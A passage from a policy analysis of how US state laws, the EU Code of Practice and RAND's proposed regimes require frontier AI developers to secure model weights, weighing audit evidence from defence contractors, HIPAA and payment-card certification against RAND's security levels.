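New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with an outside standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), preferred it to California's law because it required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, which gave the public recourse against companies that failed to provide them. The governor then negotiated a replacement and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text has no general duty of reasonable security.

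Americans for Responsible Innovation also argued that SB 53 would be hard to keep current, and wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. Legislators acknowledged in the law that it may become outdated, but their remedy was an annual report from a state agency. This complicates the claim that plans keep pace with technology, because developers can update their plans whenever they like, but only the California legislature can change the law's list of subjects or add a minimum level of security.

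New York has given its regulator slightly more room. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may adopt rules to implement it. The department has experience writing specific requirements, and the FTC used its cybersecurity rules as a model for the 2021 Safeguards Rule. However, the additional powers that the statute mentions concern reporting and publication. The office could probably require developers to send it their frameworks, but it would have a weaker legal basis for telling them which controls to use.

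#### Illinois

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315 in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a framework containing the same clause on weights and to hire an independent auditor every year to check the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement.

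Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general.

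The auditor's access matters especially for weights, because the public may see little of this part of the plan. All three states let developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights is an obvious candidate for redaction. But the Illinois auditor must get the unredacted version. An auditor who knows the defences in detail is also a security risk, so the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

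NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* defends the audit but calls it relatively modest, because it checks whether developers follow their own frameworks, not whether the safeguards are adequate. The Center considers this sensible while experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but says the audit can work only if developers publish concrete frameworks. An auditor could accurately report that a company had fully complied with its plan even if that plan was too weak to stop a competent thief from stealing the weights.

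The duty to report incidents also leaves out most thefts of weights. New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for months, and this provision would not require the developer to tell the state.

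### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union combines the developer's plan with an outside standard. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is a general standard, much like the FTC's "reasonable", and a developer cannot satisfy it by writing a weak plan and following it.

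The European Commission released its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's requirements. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted its safety and security chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

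A developer that signs the Code has to set a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors that its security is intended to stop. The appropriate security measures depend on this goal, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer that names foreign intelligence services takes on a much more demanding task than one that names only criminals and its own disloyal staff. Setting the goal is therefore close to choosing one of RAND's security levels.

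The Code also lists measures for protecting the parameters (its word for weights) of unreleased models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the developer has to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the parameters. Researchers may make copies for their experiments, and a company cannot guard a copy it has forgotten about. The developer also has to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, which are those outside its control, such as an employee's own laptop.

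The developer must also prevent unauthorised access to the parameters while they are in transit between systems or in long-term or temporary storage. It must limit access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to staff who need to be there, and regularly inspect those sites for unauthorised people and devices. ALLAI also lists more general measures against insider threats, network intrusions and the exploitation of software flaws.

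This is much more specific than any of the American state laws, which cover all of it with the phrase "cybersecurity practices". A European regulator who found copies of the weights missing from the register could cite a definite failure, even if the developer's own plan had been vague. A register helps against almost any thief, but the Security Goal still determines how demanding the other requirements are, because the effort needed to keep outsiders off the network depends on which outsiders the developer has in mind.

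#### Substitutes for the listed measures

The Code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the Act through other appropriate methods. A developer that considers a listed measure unsuitable can therefore protect its weights differently and argue that the result is adequate. For example, it might move the weights between buildings on sealed drives under guard instead of sending them over a network.

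The Safeguards Rule allows substitutes, known as compensating controls, only within a fixed list of duties, and the firm's own Qualified Individual approves them without asking the FTC first. In Europe, the developer has to be able to defend its alternative to the Commission, which is more independent than a company officer but may know less about how the company's systems work.

Phillips and Wilson expected caution to keep financial firms from using substitutes, and the same caution could discourage developers from departing from the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If regulators come to see it as a minimum standard, the optional code will work much like a list of requirements, with a heavy burden on developers who want to do something else.

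To keep the Code from going out of date, the drafters asked the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, to keep supplementing it with guidance as the technology develops. In the same statement, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the drafters expected this threshold to cover more companies than that.

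### SAFE-AI, a plan the government approves

Mitch and colleagues outline an illustrative regime, SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI), in which the developer writes the security plan but the government sets the goal and decides whether the plan is good enough. Congress would have to create it by law. The regulator would be a body in the Department of Commerce, built from the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently evaluates models for companies that volunteer. The President would appoint the regulator's five board members, and the Senate would confirm them.

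Each developer would first register its models and report how much computation it had used to train them. Developers above 10²⁶ operations would be in the highest tier and those between 10²³ and 10²⁶ in the middle one. Developers below 10²³ would meet a baseline of named controls and certify their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that training computation is only a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, but a regulator can apply these thresholds without first evaluating every model.

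Developers in the upper two tiers would then look for weaknesses in their systems, buildings, staffing and suppliers, and write a site security plan. Middle-tier plans would show how the company meets the baseline. Developers in the highest tier would also have to achieve stated results, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights, but could choose their own methods. The government would review each plan before approving it, so a company could not comply by promising very little.

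The regulator's inspectors would also check whether the company was following the plan by visiting sites, interviewing staff and comparing the document with the company's practices. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would try to break in, as they already do free of charge for defence contractors. These penetration tests could reveal that a plan is too weak even if the company has followed it. The Illinois audit is not designed to do that, and few private auditors could imitate a foreign intelligence service as well as the NSA can.

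All covered developers would have to report significant incidents, including unauthorised access and the removal of data, within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. They would also file quarterly reports with figures such as how long they took to detect intrusions. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

A developer that failed an inspection would first get a corrective plan with deadlines, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. If the developer missed them, the regulator could impose fines that rose with the seriousness of the violation. For severe or repeated violations, the regulator could stop the developer from training or deploying frontier models until it had fixed the problem. Suspension can protect weights before anyone steals them. By contrast, the penalty provisions of New York's RAISE Act only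 let the attorney general sue for money after a developer has broken its plan.

The approval stage is the hardest part of the proposal. An official would have to decide whether a plan could stop a foreign state, even though security experts disagree about what that takes. Mitch and colleagues concede that the government may lack the expertise, yet a lack of government expertise was one of the main reasons for letting developers write the plans. The requirements for the highest tier also generally aim only at RAND's SL3 and SL4, so they would not be expected to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

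### RAND's three lighter options and the White House accord

Mitch and colleagues also describe three options that demand less of the industry. The first, SecureAI Authorization, would use the government's power as a customer. A developer that wanted federal agencies to use its models would write a security plan and pass an outside assessment to get an authorisation lasting perhaps two years, which the government could suspend or revoke. At present, developers can offer models to agencies through government-approved cloud services without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where they build them.

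The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data. For models that handle Secret and Top Secret material, the requirements would match SL5, which is higher than SAFE-AI's target and was considered out of reach by RAND in 2024. Developers could avoid the SL5 requirements by not seeking work that involves such material.

The Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) would be an industry consortium whose members would write the standards, submit to outside audits and appear in a public register of certified models. Members would have to accept its rules and could lose their certification for breaking them. But joining would be voluntary, so companies unwilling to accept that risk could stay out. The consortium would have no legal power unless the government granted it some.

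The fourth option leaves security to the companies, but the government would work with them on technical standards, share threat intelligence, test their defences and help vet employees. Mitch and colleagues compared all four options as follows.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI: legally required standards | High | High | High |
| SecureAI: condition of federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
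| FASSO: industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since none of these regimes exists, and they depend mainly on how much power each regime would have over an uncooperative developer. In favour of the industry option, Mitch and colleagues also argue that expensive or complicated controls are not always the most effective, and that companies may be better than officials at finding those that achieve the most for their cost. Companies may also comply more willingly with standards they helped to write, whereas government rules might encourage them to do only the minimum. Mitch and colleagues say that strict government standards may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that a more moderate view of the risk could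 justify one of the lighter options.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closest to the fourth option. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Illinois, by contrast, legally requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

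The FTC might still be able to enforce the accord indirectly, as it did when it charged GoDaddy with deception over the company's Privacy Shield claim. It could bring a similar charge against an AI company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it, if the FTC could show that the claim mattered to consumers.

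## Do written requirements improve security or only compliance?

Phillips and Wilson, the two commissioners who opposed the 2021 Safeguards Rule, feared that a list of required controls would teach firms to tick boxes, while the majority expected it to make customers' data safer. Their disagreement involves three separate questions. For multifactor authentication, these are whether it keeps intruders out, whether a law requiring it gets companies to install it, and whether companies that install it end up safer overall, after counting whatever they neglected in the meantime. Multifactor authentication could work perfectly but achieve nothing because companies ignored the law, or companies could install it everywhere and still lose their data to a thief who bribed an employee.

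Several American industries have had written security rules for years, and auditors have examined some of the companies. The audits provide much evidence on whether companies install the required controls, but very little on whether doing so makes them safer.

### The regimes RAND compared

RAND's comparison is the widest. Mitch and colleagues picked regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect, and whether companies must take part. All of them apply mainly to organisations outside government. The researchers refer to seven regimes but list eight, and a later table comparing them omits the one for cloud services.

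| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (lapsed in 2023) | High-risk chemical plants | Department of Homeland Security |
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The electric grid | NERC, an industry body, with a federal regulator |
| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | Department of Defense |
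| Defence contract clause on cybersecurity | Sensitive but unclassified defence information | Department of Defense |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | Federal government |
| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Payment-card standard | Card data | A card-industry council |

Choosing varied cases is a sensible way to collect design ideas, but it provides poor evidence of which design works because the regimes differ in industry, attackers, budget and age as well as in the wording of their rules. If nuclear plants suffer fewer thefts than clinics, the wording may not be the reason. Mitch and colleagues add that some features of each regime reflect political bargains, so they do not recommend copying any of them. They also could not rank the approaches because there was little public data on the firms' security.

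Their 17 interviews, held between January and March 2025, could not fill that gap. The researchers mostly asked which controls AI developers find hard and where the government could help. They approached several dozen federal experts, but a new administration had just taken office and some were reluctant to talk. Few of the interviewees worked at AI developers at the time.

One interviewee, a security manager, said that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. Others thought prescriptive standards were too rigid for real sites. One expert described organisations that treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have finished the list. The audits that Mitch and colleagues cite are better evidence than these informed opinions because the auditors examined what organisations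 had done.

### Defence contractors who vouched for themselves

The Department of Defense (DoD) requires contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to follow a list of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The list covers logins, access, storage devices and much else. For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied.

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's Office of Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information on their own networks. For the resulting report, *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because their contracts had expired, they held no such information, or they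 kept it on government systems. The auditors added one company they had examined before and reviewed the controls at nine of the resulting ten.

All nine contractors had weaknesses. According to the audit's summary, seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, but the detailed findings list gaps at all nine. Two did not use it to protect their networks, and the other seven did not use it on some workstations. Seven companies allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and three did not properly generate and review the records that would reveal an intruder.

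The contractors had left some requirements unmet rather than complying only on paper, sometimes for reasons a manager could defend. At one small company, which the auditors call Contractor D, the system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship and not standard for a small business. The same company left unattended computers unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords. Contractor F thought it controlled entry to its building well enough to do without multifactor authentication.

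The list also let contractors set some of the details. It required computers to lock after a period of inactivity and limited failed logins, but gave no number for either. The auditors accepted the failed-login limits that five contractors had set after weighing the risk. When the auditors recommended a standard 15-minute lockout and 15-character passwords, the department's information office replied that federal rules prohibited it from imposing them, but the auditors disagreed.

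The gaps had gone unnoticed because hardly anyone had checked for them. A lawyer for a Navy command considered a contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight. The Army official responsible for Contractor D's contract did not know it contained a security clause. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two contractors were fully compliant because each had written a security plan for addressing its weaknesses. The auditors replied that a plan gives no basis for judging whether the controls exist or work. The same objection applies to the state AI laws, which rely on plans that developers write.

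The audit prompted some quick repairs, but slower contractors need follow-up checks. Contractor A set up multifactor authentication during the audit and locked the accounts of users who did not activate it. Contractor E shortened its lockout time. The auditors had reported weaknesses at Contractor H in March 2018. By that November, it had bought a tool to record activity on its network but had set it up on only 18 of more than 200 machines and other assets, and it still let staff copy sensitive files to any portable device.

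The auditors did not choose the nine companies at random, so the audit cannot establish how common these failures were among the 12,075 companies. It also did not test whether the missing controls led to thefts. The auditors noted that 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but they did not compare contractors that had the controls with those that lacked them. The audit is therefore strong evidence that companies can fail to install a required control when no one verifies compliance, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the control works.

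A later audit by the same office covered ten academic and industry research partners, and MeriTalk, a trade news site, reports that four of them did not enforce multifactor authentication. That is fewer than the earlier seven or nine, but the groups are different and too small to show a trend. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew on the office's audits and on its support for investigations under the Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative.

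The department kept the written requirements but changed how it checks compliance. Under its revised certification programme, according to Mitch and colleagues, many contractors must pass an independent assessment to win a contract. This probably gets more controls installed, but many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that the security rules for defence work keep them out of the market.

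### Health care and the missing risk assessments

Critics of checklists usually want companies to assess their own risks and choose suitable safeguards. Health care has had a rule roughly like this for about two decades. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires each organisation to analyse and manage its risks and to have "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for electronic patient records.

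The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces the rule, audited a sample of organisations in 2016 and 2017. HHS (2020) announced that most of them had failed to implement the requirements for risk analysis and risk management. A flexible rule depends on these requirements, because an organisation that has not studied its risks has no basis for choosing its safeguards. The audit results are therefore evidence against the idea that flexible wording alone makes organisations think carefully about security.

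OCR's checking was also limited. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) describes 207 audits, all desk reviews of documents. They covered at most 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's audit protocol. Only two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and none concerned physical or technical protection, so an audit could have missed a hospital's lack of working login controls.

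OCR did not require the organisations it audited to correct their failings. It identified more than 70 with serious compliance problems but opened only three follow-up reviews, one of them about security. It had planned full on-site audits, but by June 2024 it had not carried out any, and it had started no new audits since 2017. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, reports that a third round began in December 2024.

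In its defence, OCR said that it could not afford to pursue every organisation with deficiencies and that it had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of carrying out a corrective plan, and it has asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The Inspector General replied that paying a penalty does not release an organisation from the rules. That seems to read the law correctly, but it does not give OCR a way to make an organisation fix its deficiencies.

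Mitch and colleagues report that OCR's investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so at that low point each investigator would have had over 16,000 to watch.

Health care has a long public record of breaches, which the defence audit lacked, but the record is weak evidence of whether the rule works. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, reported breaches affecting at least 500 people rose by 87 percent between 2016 and 2022, while smaller breaches rose by 10 percent. This increase does not prove that the rule fails, because criminals were turning to ransomware over the same years, and attacks on hospitals could have succeeded more often for reasons unrelated to the law. To separate the effect of the rule from that of ransomware, researchers would need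 similar organisations outside the rule, but the rule covers nearly every American hospital.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) could have compared later breaches at the organisations it audited with those at similar organisations it did not audit. The comparison would have been imperfect, since volunteers may be more careful than others, but far better than nothing. However, OCR did not monitor the outcomes of its audits. Its required annual report to Congress covers complaints, compliance reviews and audits. Those figures show how busy the office has been, but not whether patients' records are safer.

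### Payment cards and the certified shop

The payment-card industry combines specific requirements with outside checks, which should work well, judging by the evidence so far. Merchants use commercial services, some approved by the industry council, to scan their websites for weaknesses, and a site that passes can be certified.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners on a site they had set up with known security weaknesses. They bought scans of it and repaired only what was needed to get it certified, as a lazy merchant might. Because they knew every flaw, they could see which ones each scanner missed and which remained on the certified site.

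Mitch and colleagues report that some scanners did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so sites could obtain certificates despite significant weaknesses. This is the best evidence for the box-ticking objection, since the researchers did exactly what the objection predicts and got the certificate. It does not show how many real merchants behave this way or that thieves found the remaining holes, though a criminal can spend at least as long probing a shop's website as a scanner does.

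The problem seems to lie less in the requirements than in the scanning. A rule that forbids serious vulnerabilities on a shop's website is a good rule, but the scanners failed to apply it. This may be partly for commercial reasons, because the merchant buys the scan, and a scanner that finds more problems gives its customer more work. The Illinois law's independence rules for auditors partly address this conflict of interest, but the developer still picks the auditor.

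Scans are also technically limited. An external scan may reveal an unpatched web server, but it would not reveal that forty contractors can copy a file they don't need. Even internal scans mainly look for known flaws in machines. RAND considers employees a major risk to model weights, so a certificate based on scanning would cover only a small part of the problem.

### Rules that went out of date

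The dissenters on the Safeguards Rule expected a list of controls to go stale. But among RAND's examples, the best-documented case of staleness came from a flexible programme for chemical plants, in which each plant chose its own measures and the government reviewed its plan.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Mitch and colleagues report that some plants considered the standards no longer relevant to them. Although an objective like "secure the computer systems" does not go out of date, plant managers seeking approval and the reviewers themselves both rely on the guidance to determine what is acceptable, so old guidance makes even a flexible rule outdated in practice.

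The electric grid's industry body, NERC, ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them because nobody could make them. NERC asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. NERC could then penalise companies that broke the standards. Making a standard enforceable gives companies a reason to follow it but does not change what it requires. In 2019, a GAO review found that the grid's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover the best practices of a leading standards organisation.

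Checking compliance can also cause delays. FedRAMP requires cloud companies to obtain a security authorisation before federal agencies use their services. It has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used services without authorisation rather than wait. A quicker, less demanding process might have led to more scrutiny of those services.

### How far the box-ticking objection holds

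The objection does not undermine the claim that a control works. A stolen password alone should not open an account that also requires a hardware key, whatever the company's motive for requiring one. The defence auditors treated this as obvious and did not try to measure it. Their findings show how partial installation weakens the protection, since an intruder with a stolen password can look for a workstation the company left out. The control also does not stop employees from stealing through their own authorized access.

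The audits' findings on adoption mostly contradict the objection that companies will faithfully follow the list and stop thinking. The defence contractors had not followed the list, and most of the audited health-care organisations had not carried out the analysis that was supposed to make them think. Companies can also neglect a flexible rule, by never writing the risk assessment or never carrying out the security plan. The specific rule at least made the contractors' failure easy to establish.

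The objection is strongest on whether firms end up safer overall. Security staff have limited time, and a law can make them spend it on the wrong task. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling the building's doors would protect the chemicals better and probably cost less. A developer's security team could similarly waste months bringing every office laptop up to a listed standard before securing the servers that hold the weights.

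How often this happens is unknown. The bank survey that Phillips and Wilson cited counted hours spent on compliance, and the card-scanner experiment tested a site that the researchers had built for it. Neither measured a firm's overall security before and after a rule took effect. Supporters of detailed rules lack this evidence too, and whether such rules improve security probably depends on the firm. A company like Contractor D, with no visitor log and an hour-long lockout, would almost certainly gain from following a list, while a company with a strong security team has more to lose because it has better uses for its staff's time.

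### What independent checking explains

The quality of the checking explains more of the difference between success and failure in these cases than the style of the rules does. Companies fell short under both a detailed list in defence and a flexible duty in health care. The defence department did not verify compliance, OCR examined only a small part of its own protocol, and the card scanners missed flaws that researchers had planted to test them. The clearest improvement in any of the audits came at Contractor A, where inspectors were on site.

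This pattern is suggestive but has two weaknesses. Audits are designed to find failures, so a collection of them will make compliance look poor. The comparison also lacks a well-measured case of strong checking. Nuclear power comes closest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant, requires reports of events that could compromise security, directs its inspections to plants with repeated or serious problems, and can revoke a licence. Mitch and colleagues describe this system but don't measure how secure the plants are. Even a good security record would be hard to attribute to the checking, because the industry also has few sites, high stakes and a regulator that can shut plants down.

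The wording of a rule still matters, partly because it determines what kind of inspector the government needs. Anyone who can read access logs could check a two-person rule on copying the weights. A rule that requires adequate protection against a named class of attacker needs inspectors who understand the attacker and can try to break in, and they are scarcer and more expensive. A legislature that writes the flexible rule without paying for these inspectors will get something like HIPAA's desk audits, in which officials read security documents and rarely examine the safeguards themselves.

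## Would the Safeguards Rule's controls protect model weights from a state?

An inspector can confirm that a company has the controls a law requires, but this does not show whether those controls would stop a criminal group or a foreign state from stealing a frontier model's weights.

A legislator could adapt the four best-known duties in the 2021 Safeguards Rule to model weights in a few lines. Everyone who accesses a system holding the weights would use multifactor authentication. The developer would encrypt the weights wherever it stored or sent them. A Qualified Individual would be in charge of their security and give the board a written report on it every year.

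Two attackers make a useful test of the rule's controls: a major criminal group, from the third of RAND's five classes of attacker, and a top state service, from the fifth. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compares a fifth-class operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using access that the state has built up over decades.

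RAND sorts its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. Seven routes involve physical access, five work through people (bribery, for instance), and five are specific to AI. Four involve running unauthorised code, four involve login credentials, and four attack the access-control system. Three bypass that system, three go through suppliers, and three reach data or networks that are supposed to be isolated. The counts do not reflect how common each route is, but they give some idea of how many routes a single control leaves open.

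### Multifactor authentication

Multifactor authentication works mainly against the credentials category, because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. RAND includes it among the basics that a company should enforce correctly first, because they address the most common attacks. A code from a text message or an app meets RAND's benchmark for SL1. SL2 requires a physical security key as the second proof, and anyone working with the weights has to use it again after a short interval, such as a minute. A text-message code would satisfy a rule that required only "multifactor authentication."

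A criminal group with only stolen passwords would probably give up or try another category of attack, and many of those remain open to it. A software flaw may let an intruder in without a login, a supplier may have its own connection to the company's systems, and an employee authorized to use the weights passes both checks legitimately.

RAND's measures against insiders begin at SL3, where employees no longer handle the weights directly but use software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading the weights out. RAND suggests allowing only 20 people to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy. Some of the experts it interviewed thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a sharp cut unnecessary or unworkable. A legislator would have to choose a number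 or ask each developer to justify its own.

A top state service has more ways around a login. It probably knows of software flaws that the manufacturers have not discovered, so even a fully updated system is exposed. It can also put pressure on staff and suppliers. At SL5, RAND expects eight independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail, and multifactor authentication could be part of one of them.

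### Encryption while the model runs

Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key, so a criminal who steals a backup drive or intercepts a transfer gets nothing useful unless the company has left the key where the criminal can get it. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore requires a dedicated system for managing keys. It also requires the company to keep weights off laptops and to control or search for stray copies.

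In ordinary use, however, a computer cannot run a model on encrypted weights. To answer a question, the chips multiply the weights by numbers that represent the question, so the machine has to decrypt the weights and keep them readable in memory. A popular model runs all day on many machines, and an intruder who gained control of one of them might reach the readable weights even if the developer had encrypted every stored copy and complied fully with the rule.

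Confidential computing narrows this gap. The chip sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside the sealed area. Before sending them, the developer can check cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and the software it is running, and withhold the weights if the proof fails.

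RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing to protect weights properly. The sealed area must resist someone with physical access to the machine. It must create the decryption key itself and never release it. It must also run only code that the developer has audited and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's answer. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions built into AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

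The technology still had gaps in March 2026. According to the SL5 Task Force, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the computer's main processor instead of the AI chip, and manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Current products also cannot stop someone from combining several approved operations to leak data. The Task Force sees promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not need to trust the main processor, and in limiting chips to blocks of code that reviewers have verified.

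Even with these gaps, today's chips could make theft much harder for a criminal group, which is less likely than a state to have someone with physical access to the servers. A state may have an agent in the data centre or influence over a supplier. It could also try to corrupt the approval of code for the sealed area, since protecting the weights depends on the people who decide what runs there.

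### The Qualified Individual and the board

Naming a Qualified Individual and reporting to the board do not directly close any of the 38 routes. They affect who makes security decisions and who learns of problems, which could be a major change at a small lender with no security staff. But frontier developers already employ security staff. The Task Force's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, though being listed does not imply endorsement of the document.

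The role is weak because the Rule makes the Qualified Individual responsible for the security programme but does not give them the authority to postpone a launch. Suppose the head of security holds this role and discovers, two weeks before a launch, that several teams can still copy the new model, and a competitor has just released a better one. The Rule lets the Qualified Individual approve substitutes for some controls, so the chief executive might press for quick approval of a substitute instead of delaying.

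Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, the security team can veto decisions about networks, products and working conditions, in practice as well as on paper, even when a veto is commercially costly. RAND calls this power "unreasonable", in quotation marks. A law could give the head of weight security a narrower veto, such as the right to stop a model from going into service until the company fixes a specified weakness.

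An annual report is also slow, since a developer can release several models before the next one. It is mainly valuable as a record, because a regulator can read what directors were told, and directors who received a written warning cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know. For weights, the report would be more useful if the board received it before each new top model was deployed.

These two duties could help against criminals by getting neglected basics fixed. For defence against a state, the board's more important decision is whether to start funding the strongest defences early, because they take years to obtain. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if directors have already funded the buildings, the staff and the work to influence chip design. A report limited to the past year's incidents would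 leave out this funding decision.

### Where the list falls on RAND's scale

RAND has not graded the Safeguards Rule, so placing it on RAND's scale requires comparing the Rule's controls with the benchmark for each level. The levels are cumulative, and the table shows some of the measures each one adds.

| Level | Access to the weights | Encryption | Limits on the file leaving | Independent layers of defence |
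|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Any second factor at login | 128-bit, in storage and over untrusted networks | Company trusts staff to keep it on company systems | None specified |
| SL2 | Physical security key | 256-bit, with managed keys | Kept on servers; company controls or searches for copies | None specified |
| SL3 | About 20 people able to make copies, with approval from several | No major addition | Software that prevents direct reading, a strict cap on output, or an isolated network | Two |
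| SL4 | Single-purpose hardware at every outside connection | Confidential computing, when available | Hardware cap on all output, such as 5 percent of the file's size per year | Four |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone | Keys that nobody can recover if lost | Fully isolated network, or a sealed device that cannot output the weights | Eight |

The Rule's controls reach roughly SL1, with some elements of SL2, though this is an inference from the comparison. Ordinary two-factor authentication and encryption in storage and transit are both SL1 measures. The Rule's requirements for monitoring and a written risk assessment go somewhat further, but none of its controls restrict how authorised staff handle the weights file the way SL3 does.

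RAND's estimates of how feasible each route is make this placement more worrying. The experts generally assumed the victim was an average technology company at SL1, which already has multifactor authentication and encrypts its weights. A developer that did only what the Rule's list requires would look much like that company. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach of criminals but feasible for state services. RAND considers SL1 reliable only against the most trivial attackers, so a criminal group would not need those eight routes.

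The listed controls are only part of the Rule, and a frontier developer that honestly included foreign intelligence services in its risk assessment would need far more than SL1. But the additional protection would come from the assessment rather than the list, and a regulator would still have to decide how much was enough. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures could stop any attacker to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

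The developers' own level of security is harder to determine. The three state AI laws require them to describe their security practices but not to grade them. In 2024 RAND found that developers' voluntary frameworks often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. In a July 2026 RAND study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. That does not establish that any particular company has reached SL2 or SL3. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that the security staff working with it consider the top level some years away.

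### Measures that developers cannot yet buy

A developer trying to reach SL4 in 2024 would have struggled to find suitable products and services. Confidential computing had limits, and RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide the necessary isolation. SL4 also requires source-code audits of the hardware, where RAND identified particularly large gaps for AI chips and network cards. Popular machine-learning software probably would not pass a strict security review because it depends on so much other code.

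The main missing product at SL5 is a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but physically cannot output its weights. Organisations that issue the internet's security certificates already use devices of this type to guard their most important keys, but those keys are tiny compared with a model. RAND knew of no version for AI models in 2024 and listed unanswered basic design questions, including how several devices would share weights during training.

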